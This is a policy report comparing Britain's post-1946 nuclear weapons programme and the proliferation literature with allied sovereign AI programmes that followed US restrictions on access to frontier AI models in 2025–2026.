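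Historians also use "cause" in different senses. In Wheeler's account, Penney's need for authority set off the January meeting, while relations with the United States supplied a motive. Gowing's "general assumptions" are long-held beliefs that made almost any trigger sufficient. The McMahon Act could have angered Bevin and strengthened his case without affecting when the meeting took place or what it decided.

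None of these historians, including those who most blame Washington, produces evidence that Britain would have gone without a bomb if Congress had not passed the Act in 1946. Wheeler comes closest to treating American conduct as essential, but his argument concerns the breakdown of the partnership, which began in 1945, and uncertainty about American protection, which would have continued even if the two countries had exchanged information.

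## Other countries and statistical studies of why states seek the bomb

The McMahon Act shut out every foreign country, and very few of them built a bomb. Losing American help was not enough to make an ally start a weapons programme, or Canada and much of western Europe would have had one. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018), a study of how alliances affect the spread of nuclear weapons, finds that only five of America's fourteen NATO allies had considered getting them by the 1970s. Only Britain and France acquired them.

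The claim that exclusion drives allies to build the bomb also fails to distinguish between two things the United States could withhold, bomb technology and a promise to defend the ally. Britain had neither in 1946, so its history can't easily show which mattered more. Countries that later had the promise without the technology help to separate the two effects.

### Canada

Canada is the closest match to Britain. It belonged to the wartime partnership, and the Act cut it off on the same day as Britain. It also had the reactor skills that Britain was trying to acquire. According to Lanoszka, the reactor and fuel that Canada later supplied to Taiwan could have produced at least ten kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, more than enough for one bomb.

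Canada built no bomb, and in 1949 its negotiators showed no interest in making one. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, leave Canada off their list of 21 countries that have had weapons programmes, but note that another researcher, Levite, counted it among the states that "tried but gave up". Part of the disagreement is over what counts as trying. Jo and Gartzke date a programme from the year a country's top leader authorised it, where they can establish this, and do not count a country as having a programme just because it has a reactor that makes plutonium.

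Britain and Canada both faced the American ban, lost the partnership and had roughly the same technical knowledge, but their governments wanted different things. Canada did not see itself as a great power, and it bordered the United States, which could hardly have ignored an attack on it. It also lost less than Britain because it had no plans for weapons plants and so had less need of American help. The comparison shows that exclusion did not make every capable ally build a bomb, but not whether exclusion was decisive for a country already inclined to build one.

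Canada's restraint was also typical. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) treats countries that go from civil nuclear power to weapons as the exception.

### France

Exclusion from American atomic secrets cannot by itself explain why French policy changed in the mid-1950s, because France had been excluded all along. French scientists worked in the Montreal laboratory during the war, but France was never a partner in the wartime project, and it remained shut out of American atomic secrets afterwards. The prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, did not authorise secret weapons research until December 1954, more than eight years after Truman signed the McMahon Act. The defence ministry released money for a prototype the following May, and France tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960.

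Several other things had changed by then, and Lanoszka emphasises security. President Eisenhower's administration was relying more on nuclear weapons to defend Europe, and French military leaders concluded that a country without its own would have little say in the alliance's plans. French leaders were also disappointed that the Americans had not used nuclear weapons to help them in Indochina. A proposed European Defence Community would have barred its members from military atomic work, and the clause drew heavy criticism in the French parliament.

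In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan gives more weight to status. He quotes the purpose of France's first five-year atomic plan, in 1951, which was "to ensure that in 10 years' time France will still be an important country". He rejects the popular view that France built the bomb because of the Suez crisis of 1956, when American and Soviet pressure forced Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt. France's decisions of 1954 and 1955 came before the crisis, and Britain had to withdraw even though it already had the bomb.

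Sagan also asks why West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland did not build nuclear weapons when they faced much the same Soviet threat as France. His list is equally good evidence against the claim that exclusion leads to a bomb, since the McMahon Act shut out all seven. Sweden fits less well than he suggests, because Jo and Gartzke record a Swedish weapons programme from 1946 to 1969. But Sweden was neutral, so its programme was not an ally's reaction to a broken partnership.

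| | Britain | Canada | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime atomic partner of the United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| American treaty promise when the weapons decision was made | None | No weapons decision | NATO, since 1949 |
| Start of weapons programme in Jo and Gartzke's list | 1941 | Not listed | 1954 |
| First test | 1952 | None | 1960 |

France, like Britain, was an imperial power that had been weakened by the war and wanted to remain important. Unlike Britain, it had an American promise of defence when it decided to build a bomb, and Britain had already shown that a European country could do it. The French case therefore suggests that a country of this kind could want a bomb even if it had an alliance and had not lost a partnership. It is weaker evidence of whether American help would have satisfied such a country, although some French officials in 1957 still hoped the United States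 would assist their national programme. Like the British in 1946, they wanted the help to build their own bomb.

### Sagan's three explanations and Britain

Sagan groups the reasons for building nuclear weapons under security, domestic politics, and norms, meaning shared beliefs about what a modern state ought to have. He argues that each explains the decisions of some countries well and others badly.

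The security explanation holds that a state builds a bomb because a rival has one or soon will, and that a state too weak to do so relies on a nuclear ally's promise instead. Sagan, who mentions Britain only in passing, reports the usual view that Britain and France built their weapons because Soviet power was growing and the American promise to defend NATO was becoming less believable. This view does not fit the British dates, because ministers made their decisions before NATO existed and, as Sagan notes in a footnote, Britain had its bomb before the Soviet Union could be sure of retaliating after an American attack. A simpler version of the security explanation fits better, because the Chiefs of Staff expected a Soviet bomb and no treaty committed the Americans to defend Britain.

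Sagan warns that scholars too often start from a decision to build the bomb and work backwards to a threat that "must" have caused it. This criticism only partly applies to the British evidence, because the Chiefs of Staff gave their advice in October 1945, before ministers approved the pile.

The domestic explanation attributes weapons programmes to scientists, officers and politicians who gain from them. India is Sagan's main example. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, Homi Bhabha, claimed that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors and separation plants. When Indira Gandhi approved India's 1974 test, nobody had asked the armed forces how the weapon would affect their war plans. Her public support rose by a third in the month after the explosion, though her crackdown on a railway strike may have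 contributed.

The Indian case only partly matches Britain's. British officials did press ministers for a decision, but the armed forces wanted the bomb from the start, and Attlee could not win votes with a secret decision. The chief objection in Britain was cost, which Bhabha played down in India.

According to the norms explanation, states want nuclear weapons for the same reason some poor countries run national airlines at a loss: they think a proper state should have them. Sagan thinks this explains France best, and it also fits much of the British evidence. Lanoszka quotes the chief scientist of the British programme calling the bomb "the discriminative test for a first class power". In 1947 a government could seek the bomb without harming its reputation, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, was two decades away. By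 the 1990s, seeking the bomb could damage a state's reputation. When Ukraine considered keeping the Soviet weapons left on its territory, the states that had most recently sought the bomb included Iraq and North Korea.

In none of the three explanations is a refusal to share technology a reason to want a bomb. If Britain wanted a bomb for security, an American promise to fight for Britain would have mattered more than drawings of the Hanford piles. If domestic politics drove the decision, the drawings would have helped supporters of the programme by making it cheaper. If norms drove it, Britain wanted the standing of having made its own bomb, which neither drawings nor American bombs would have given it. A refusal could still strengthen an existing wish for a bomb, as Bevin's reported anger suggests.

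*Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a reply to Sagan, argues that security cannot be treated as just one of three explanations, because threats also influence domestic politics and norms. The British case gives this some support, since officials who cared about prestige also cited the country's vulnerability. The argument would be hard to test, however, because almost any motive can be traced to some threat.

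### What the statistical studies measure

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided the path to a bomb into three stages and used hazard models, which estimate how a country's circumstances change its chance of reaching the next stage in a given year. They found that proliferation was strongly associated with external threats and the lack of a great power's security guarantee, and also associated with economic development and weak ties to the world economy. A refusal to share technology is not among these factors. Britain in 1946 was a developed country that expected to face a hostile nuclear power and had no formal guarantee, so a bomb programme there would be no surprise.

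Jo and Gartzke distinguish between having a weapons programme and having a weapon. To measure which countries could build a weapon, they counted seven resources and skills, including uranium deposits, nuclear engineers and electricity supply. Their data contain 8,278 yearly observations of 192 countries between 1938 and 2002, but only 21 of those countries had a weapons programme. The way researchers treat a few of them can therefore affect the results a lot.

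Jo and Gartzke date Britain's programme from October 1941, when the wartime project began, and treat it as continuous even though Britain merged its work with the American project. On this dating, as on Wheeler's, the McMahon Act came too late to have started the programme. But Jo and Gartzke give India and Iran two separate programmes each, with a gap between them. If they had done the same for Britain, they would have had to date its second programme from either 1945 or 1947, and historians disagree over the same choice. Such dates can be uncertain. Their notes list Yugoslavia's programme as starting in 1948, but the explanation below the list gives 1953.

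Studies of American protection are more relevant to allies. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that security guarantees make the countries that receive them significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

Lanoszka is more sceptical. He writes that over half of the thirty or so states that have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945 were aligned with the United States. That proportion is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States tended to protect countries in danger, which were also the most likely to want a bomb. His more useful point is that allies judge a promise by the troops that back it. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw all American ground forces from South Korea.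 In the month of Carter's election, the South Korean president, Park Chung Hee, had reportedly told an adviser to develop the nuclear industry fully "without making much noise". Lanoszka admits that it is uncertain how far weapons work went in those years.

Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that a state needs both willingness and opportunity to build the bomb. It is willing if it faces a grave threat that no reliable ally covers, and it has the opportunity if it is powerful compared with its adversaries. They conclude that only very powerful states and weak states without a firm guarantee come to see the bomb as essential. Britain in 1947 could go in either group. Its empire and industry made it powerful compared with most countries, but it was weak compared with the Soviet Union and had no alliance with Washington. In either case, a binding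 American promise of defence would have addressed the threat more directly than atomic information.

*How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, a chapter in an MIT Press book, argues that a convincing promise of protection may also make allies fear being dragged into a nuclear war they do not want, and that they may respond by setting limits on their protector or building up their own forces. British governments had this fear once American bombers were based in their country, which is why they kept asking to be consulted. This fear came too late to explain the decision to build a bomb, but it may help to explain why NATO did not make Britain give up its programme.

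### Why refusals are hard to study

Even if protection makes allies less likely to build a bomb, technical help seems to make states more likely to build one. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, used new data on transfers of sensitive nuclear material and technology and found that they were an important cause of proliferation. States that could make a bomb more easily, because of foreign help or their own industry, were more likely to make one. By that logic, Britain would have built its bomb sooner with full exchange, as the engineering evidence also suggests.

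But the countries that suppliers help or refuse are not a random sample. Suppose ten governments want a bomb and ask for reactor drawings, while ninety do not want one and never ask. Suppliers help five of the ten and refuse the rest. Both groups of five will probably build more bombs than the ninety. A researcher who compared the refused countries with everyone else would conclude that refusal leads to bombs, even if it had delayed them. Comparing the helped countries with everyone else would make help look more effective than it was.

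Suppliers also choose whom to help. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found very little evidence that concern about proliferation explained them. If suppliers mostly help friendly states, it is hard to separate the effect of the help from that of the friendship.

Britain, too, asked for plant information because it already planned to build a pile. Australia's case shows that a weapons programme that follows a refusal was not necessarily caused by it. According to Lanoszka, Australia tried to obtain tactical nuclear weapons from Britain between 1956 and 1963, and when this failed it began trying to develop its own. But it had wanted the weapons before the refusal, and it was also worried about how reliable its protectors were. Britain announced in 1968 that it would withdraw its forces from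 Southeast Asia. In 1973 a new Australian government ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, largely for domestic reasons. Jo and Gartzke do not count Australia as having had a programme.

Taiwan was much less able than Britain to build a bomb alone. When it tried to buy a plutonium extraction plant from a West German firm, American officials objected and West Germany made the firm cancel the sale. Taiwan kept looking for other routes into the 1980s, but the refusal made a bomb very hard to obtain, and it never got one. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, a large stock of uranium and its own chemical industry, so a refusal could only slow it down.

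A fair test of whether refusing nuclear help leads an ally to build its own bomb would need a refusal unrelated to the ally's plans. The McMahon Act comes closer to this than most, because Congress did not aim it at Britain. But the Act applied to every country, which leaves none for comparison, and only Britain and Canada lost an existing partnership. Of those two, only Britain built a bomb, and two cases are too few for any statistical method.

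### Independent and dependent bombs

The case studies are more informative about the kind of programme that exclusion produces. Vipin Narang's *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* distinguishes four ways of pursuing a bomb: hedging by keeping the option open, sprinting for a weapon, hiding the work, and working under a powerful ally's protection. Britain was in effect hedging when it approved a pile in 1945 without authorising a weapon. After January 1947 it was closer to sprinting, though it did not move very fast. Ministers kept the work secret from the public, but this was not hiding in Narang's sense, because the Americans knew about the piles and Britain had no need to fear that anyone would bomb them.

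Lanoszka classifies Britain as a "partially subordinated" nuclear-armed ally. He says it was motivated by having faced Germany alone in 1940 and by the wish for prestige, with fear of American abandonment as a further motive. He argues that Britain would have preferred to develop the bomb with the United States, but the McMahon Act prevented this. He dates the Maud committee's finding to July 1940, a year too early, but his argument does not depend on the date.

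He is mainly interested in what happened after sharing resumed. Britain agreed to host sixty American Thor missiles, which British crews would operate while the United States kept custody of the warheads. When British missile projects proved unsatisfactory, Harold Macmillan's government relied on an American missile, Skybolt. This led to a crisis when President John F. Kennedy's administration decided to cancel it. The two governments settled on Polaris, a submarine-launched missile for which Britain would make the warheads and submarines. Some of President Lyndon Johnson's advisers later wanted to use Britain's money troubles to persuade it to give up Polaris, but Johnson decided against trying.

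France received no comparable help. It developed a nuclear force that did not depend on American technology, refused to join a NATO nuclear fleet under American leadership, and left the alliance's military command in 1966. Lanoszka attributes the difference between France and Britain mainly to France's stronger economy, which gave Washington less to threaten it with. American help also contributed to the difference, because Britain came to depend on it.

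## AI exclusivity and allied sovereign programmes

After 1958 Britain agreed to depend on American weapon designs, while France developed its own. Allied governments face a similar choice over advanced AI, because a few American companies make most of the strongest models. In 2026 the US government twice limited Britain's access to new models but relented within weeks both times.

Several allies have started sovereign AI programmes, which are government-backed efforts to secure computing power or advanced models under national control. These programmes may be a reaction to exclusivity, a leading state's refusal to share a powerful technology with its allies. The tests applied to the British bomb also apply here. They are whether the programme came before the refusal, whether its stated reasons depended on the refusal, and whether the ally's effort rose and fell with its access to the technology.

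### What the United States has restricted

American restrictions on AI began with chips. On 13 January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that sorted countries into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips. Britain, Canada, South Korea and fifteen other close partners could buy them with few limits. Most other countries faced caps, and the existing bans on China, Russia and other adversaries remained. The rule also controlled exports of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of the most powerful closed models.

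Most members of the European Union fell into the middle group, and the European Commission objected publicly. President Donald Trump's administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, so allies faced a threat to their chip supply but no loss.

Relations then improved. In September 2025 Trump and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, nuclear energy and other fields. In the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack".

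The next restriction came from a company, the American AI developer Anthropic. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find previously unknown flaws in software. It gave the model only to selected organisations that could use it to protect their systems, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was able to examine the model, and later that month the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026) that AISI had tested and verified Anthropic's claims. The EU had less success. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a Commission spokesperson was still looking forward in July to "intensifying" talks about access, although the EU could already use a cybersecurity model from Anthropic's rival, OpenAI.

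The US government began to claim priority access to AI models in June. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI, describes an executive order that invited companies to show the government their most capable models before showing them to any "trusted partner". Compliance was voluntary, but the threshold for which models the order covered was classified.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was on general sale. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

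The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. It considered the problem minor because other public models could find the same software flaws. It also said AISI had helped to test those safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so British testers had worked on a model that the order then barred them from using.

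Starmer's government asked for an exemption over the following weekend. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that a source close to Trump had told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. About two weeks after the order, Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Washington lifted all the controls on 30 June, but the Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose them.

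Britain lost access again in September, but only to early testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations, and Kelly (2026) noted in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI had never before missed the company's pre-release tests. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) cites a senior official in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* who told Politico that the developers were American and that Washington treated all new frontier models this way. That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's work on Fable 5 a few months earlier, unless the US government had finished its own tests first.

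The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher describes the September instruction as an order, but a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), calls it a request. If it was a request, Anthropic gave up a working partnership with AISI though no law required it to, as American officials had done with Britain in early 1946.

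The most recent case went differently. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and kept their methods secret. The Americans briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed the discovery was real, but neither company's announcement suggests that any ally received the methods.

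### Which came first

The table compares seven allied commitments with these restrictions. The June order was the first American government measure that took advanced AI away from allied users.

| Programme | Date | Size | Position relative to the restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | December 2024 | Up to C$2 billion | A month before the chip rule |
| Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan | 13 January 2025 | At least 20 times more public computing power by 2030 | Same day as the chip rule |
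| EU AI gigafactories | February 2025 | €20 billion | After the chip rule, before it was due to apply |
| South Korea's national model project | August 2025 | About 530 billion won | After the chip rule's withdrawal |
| Britain's Sovereign AI fund | 16 April 2026 | £500 million | Two months before the June order |
| Britain's AI hardware plan | 8 June 2026 | £1.1 billion | Four days before the June order |
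| Britain's pre-Budget AI package | 24 October 2026 | £60 million more for the fund and £120 million more for AISI | After both cutoffs |

Canada wanted computing capacity at home for its researchers and companies. It could not have been responding to the American chip rule, which in any case put it in the most favoured group. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) came out on the day the rule was announced, so it was finished before the rule was public. In the government's response to the plan, ministers accepted the twentyfold target because they thought Britain needed the expansion to keep pace.

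The EU's programme is more likely to have been a reaction to the American chip rule. The Commission announced its gigafactories, very large computing centres for training AI models, four weeks after the rule put most member states in its middle group. But it had begun a network of smaller "AI factories" the year before, so the rule may have helped the Commission argue for larger centres without giving it the idea.

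South Korea chose five teams to build national models in August 2025, when no American restriction applied to it and an earlier American rule that favoured it had been withdrawn. An American refusal of access therefore cannot explain its programme, unless Korean officials were guarding against a future one.

The British fund most closely resembles the plutonium pile, which ministers approved before Congress passed the McMahon Act. Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, presented it as a way to invest in British companies and give them free time on public supercomputers and faster visas for their staff. By then Britain already had access to Mythos Preview through AISI and a new technology deal with Washington. Kendall promised the hardware plan in April, and Koopman (2026) reported it on 8 June in *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race*.

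RUSI mentions two other projects that appeared close to the June order. One is a European Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes a proposed law to expand the EU's computing infrastructure. The other is a plan by a group of companies, including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, to design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI thinks the order encouraged "an even greater push" for sovereignty. The word "greater" implies that the push already existed, which fits the timing, since the Commission could hardly have prepared a package of laws in a few days.

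### The reasons governments gave

The order of events would matter less if governments had started their programmes early because they expected to lose access. British ministers worried about dependence before any cutoff. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, Kendall said that Britain must not be "over reliant on other countries" for the technologies behind its future prosperity. At RUSI in April 2026, she defined AI sovereignty as reducing dependence and increasing resilience in areas of national importance, and said it did not mean going it alone.

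Kendall gave economic reasons at least as much weight. She estimated that 5 percent of the world market for AI chips would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue. In *24 Months*, an essay she wrote after announcing the hardware plan, she complained that Britain had made discoveries in earlier waves of technology while other countries got the jobs and taxes. Nobody in Attlee's government could have made this argument for the bomb, because plutonium for weapons earned nothing. Dalton and Cripps resisted the cost for that reason, whereas a finance minister may see a subsidy to an AI company as an investment. Britain would have this economic motive even if the United States shared every AI model as soon as it was finished.

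Kendall also wanted influence. She told the RUSI audience that Britain should become a "keystone" in the world's technology, an indispensable partner that others could not easily exclude. In *24 Months* she described a British company worth a trillion pounds as a ticket to a seat at the global table. Some of Attlee's ministers reasoned similarly when they hoped that an atomic programme would improve their chances of American cooperation. Britain would have reason to want such influence even without a cutoff, though a cutoff makes the lack of it more obvious.

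Her argument about national security comes closest to the fear of being at America's mercy. She wrote that a nation unable to "run, evaluate and secure" advanced AI on its own terms had outsourced part of its defence. She had companies in mind as well as Washington. In a speech to London Tech Week, days before the June order, Kendall justified "greater sovereign control" by pointing out that five companies controlled 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. Companies can withdraw a product or raise its price without a government order. In 1946, by contrast, Britain depended on a state that had no commercial interest in keeping it as a customer.

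The public case hardly changed after the two cutoffs. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) quotes Narayan as saying that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas", almost the argument Kendall had made at Bloomberg. This is some evidence that losing access gave ministers no new reason, but they had just recovered AISI's access by lobbying quietly and had good reason not to criticise Washington in a press release. Attlee complained to Truman in private messages in 1946, which historians did not read until decades later. The equivalent British papers of 2026 may show more resentment than the speeches do.

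Outside the government, people were blunter. PoliticsHome asked what would happen if an irritable American president decided to "pull the plug" on Britain's access to American technology. Its example was the International Criminal Court, whose officials lost access to email accounts after Trump imposed sanctions on it. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reports that the June order shocked Canada's technology industry.

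### What happened when access changed

If exclusion drove British policy, the government should have done less while it had good access and more after losing it. But it did not do less while access was good. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published two months after Washington withdrew the chip rule, called computing power a critical enabler of "sovereign capability". The Sovereign AI fund came seven months after the Technology Prosperity Deal.

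Britain was also relying more on the Americans. Just Security, an American online journal, argued that the 2025 deal would leave Britain "more beholden" to US technology firms, since most of the companies involved were American. It called this a premature but reversible sacrifice of AI sovereignty. The government evidently thought it could both welcome American data centres and back British companies. Attlee's officials had taken the same approach in early 1946, when they planned British piles and asked for American engineers to help start them.

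After the cutoffs, the clearest change was in what industry asked for. On 28 September, four days after Politico's report, Koopman (2026) reported in *Resilience or reliance* that technology executives wanted more than £20 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure, forty times the original Sovereign AI fund. The executives had a financial interest in this spending, as the British air force had in the bomb, and the cutoffs gave them a good argument for it.

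The government gave them far less. In October it added £60 million to the fund, an increase of 12 percent, along with money for chip design, cyber defence and AISI. Its commitments before the first cutoff were much larger than those in the five months afterwards. This is only weak evidence that the cutoffs had little effect, because budgets take longer than a few months to change and Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister in the meantime.

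The October package also shows how far Britain remains from independence. It includes a new laboratory for biological threats, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for their models, more than three times the extra money for the Sovereign AI fund. If Washington repeated the June order, the laboratory could suddenly lose its most useful tools.

Britain responded first by lobbying in both June and September. The lobbying failed once and succeeded once, and the success restored access faster than any domestic programme could have replaced it. The extra £120 million for AISI may help to protect that access, because American companies have a reason to readmit British testers who find problems the companies have missed. British uranium similarly gave Washington a reason to reopen talks in 1947, but it was a stronger asset because the Americans could not produce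 more of it themselves, whereas they have their own testing body.

Other allies also tried to keep what access they could while looking for alternatives. In July, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington was deciding which allies could use the most capable models and that Europe was tired of waiting. Yet the EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led scheme to secure supplies of chips and minerals. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments had decided to work with the Americans where they could and "build around what we can't".

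In the atomic negotiations of 1949, Britain compromised on where bombs were made but insisted on having some of its own. With AI, a government may likewise want its own companies to train the model, want a copy of the weights on its own computers, or only want assurance that nobody abroad can switch the service off. Britain's fund and hardware plan mainly serve the first aim. The June order threatened the third, and a British copy of an American model would have been a quicker remedy than a British model.

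Kendall's phrase "run, evaluate and secure" fits this reading, since a country can run a model it did not build. But a copy of the weights in London would be at least as sensitive as bombs stored in Britain, because a thief could duplicate the weights. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. American officials who worry about theft at home are unlikely to want more copies abroad.

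### Nuclear history in the argument over a shared project

PoliticsHome compares AI with nuclear weapons in the 1940s and the space race. In *What happens if America shuts off your AI*, a column in The New World, Taylor reports that others have likened AI spending to the nuclear arms race. Taylor argues that the June order set a precedent for hoarding AI, even though Washington reversed it, and asks what middle powers should do. Arms races are between rivals, so the comparison explains little about how allies react when one of them refuses to share.

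Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew on the British case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to take charge of building superhuman AI within a few years and thought it should bring in close democratic allies. His model was the Quebec Agreement. Britain would contribute London-based Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their place in the chip supply chain. A wider group of countries would receive civilian benefits, as under Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme.

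An ally should be wary of that model. The Quebec Agreement gave Britain no secure claim to American help once the bomb worked. A country that joined an AI version would need to settle in advance what it could keep once the project succeeded. It would also need Congress to approve the agreement, which Congress never did for the Quebec Agreement. These are inferences from the British experience, and Aschenbrenner does not make them.

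*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, found it unclear whether centralising work on AGI would make a dangerous race more or less likely, or whether it would improve security. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The paper's main objection was that a single project would concentrate too much power. The events of September 2026 suggest that having several American companies to buy from gives allies only limited protection. The White House asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their models, and competition between the two companies did not help AISI.

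Forethought's later paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) looked for a better precedent than the Manhattan Project. Intelsat, an American-led organisation founded in 1964, ran a worldwide system of communications satellites. Member countries voted in proportion to their shares, and the United States began with more than half. Under such a scheme, allies would have a defined stake, which Britain never had in the American bomb, but they would not have control in a dispute with Washington. Control was the issue on which Britain and the United States failed to agree in 1949.

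In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected to an American crash programme for a different reason, which was that they thought China would see it as a bid for dominance and might respond with sabotage. Their argument also relies on nuclear history, specifically the idea that rivals deter each other. If they are right, allies that joined the project would share the risk of retaliation, just as hosting American bombers exposed Britain to Soviet attack.

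A more modest proposal would open American computers to allied scientists. War on the Rocks, a defence website, argues for letting Britain and Australia into the research arrangements that the US government's Genesis programme gives American industry. Both countries already belong to AUKUS, a defence pact with the United States that is meant to cover AI. The website argues that China could not match the combination of allied researchers and American computing power. Carroll Wilson's 1949 plan for British weapon scientists rested on similar reasoning, and would have left the final decision to the Americans.

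Allies could also pool their efforts without waiting for Washington. *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, warns against building "rickety national silos" and wants Britain's fund to back open-source work with European and Commonwealth partners. It argues that no ally could pay for such a capability alone. The closest atomic equivalent is Canada's contribution to the British programme.

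### How far the 1946 case carries over

The table lists the main similarities and differences. "Inference" in the last column means that the comparison is this report's own, even if a named writer supplies the facts about AI.

| | Britain and the bomb | Allies and AI | Who makes the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Rivalry with the Soviet Union | Rivalry with China | PoliticsHome, Taylor |
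| Form of partnership | Quebec Agreement | A possible project shared by democracies | Aschenbrenner |
| Basis of access | Private wartime promises | Voluntary access for testers | Inference |
| Treatment of allies | Same ban as for enemies | Same ban as for enemies in June 2026 | Inference |
| Owner of the technology | The US government | Private companies with foreign customers | Inference |
| Legal form | Act of Congress | Letters and requests from the executive | Inference |
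| Other suppliers | None | Chinese models that anyone can download | Inference |
| Main shortage | Plant know-how and skilled people | Chips and computing power | Inference |
| Keeping up | One design lasted for years | Models date within months | Inference |

The closest similarity is reliance on one ally's goodwill. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes AISI's early access to models as "a system of patronage" that depended on the American companies and, officials now suspect, on the US government. The promise Britain received at Hyde Park also depended on American goodwill. British experts had contributed to the technology in both cases, but this gave them no right to use the result.

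The June order also resembled the McMahon Act in covering every foreigner, whether a British official, a Canadian employee of Anthropic or a Chinese intelligence officer. But the order harmed Americans too, because Anthropic switched the models off for its domestic customers, whereas no American lost anything useful in 1946 when British engineers stopped receiving plant drawings. People harmed by a ban on a commercial product can press the government to lift it, and Anthropic said publicly that it disagreed with the order and was working to restore access.

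Private ownership therefore gives allies a friend inside the United States that Attlee did not have, though how much a company can help depends on its relations with Washington. RUSI points out that the government had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute with the Defense Department, and that a company in that position has little leverage to refuse requests. RUSI also thinks companies may value giving the US government early access because it helps them win contracts.

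The restrictions were easier to remove than the McMahon Act because of their legal form. The Commerce Department lifted an order it had made by letter after 18 days, while the McMahon Act, a statute, kept American weapon designs from Britain until 1958. But the government can reimpose restrictions by executive order or letter just as quickly. An ally that depends on American models faces a smaller loss at any one time than Britain did, but with less warning and perhaps more often.

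Allies can also turn to another supplier, whereas nobody was offering Britain a plutonium plant in 1946. Chinese companies now publish the weights of capable models, and a government that has downloaded a copy can keep using it whatever Beijing or Washington does later. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that Singapore's national programme builds on them. RUSI expects American restrictions to push more countries towards Chinese models.

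Such models make a national programme less urgent for ordinary uses like office work and customer service, but they help less where a country needs the best available system. RUSI notes that closed models are, for now, still the best at working out how to exploit software flaws. A British bomb tested seven years after the first American one could still destroy a city, but a cyber defence tool a year behind the attacker's may miss the attack.

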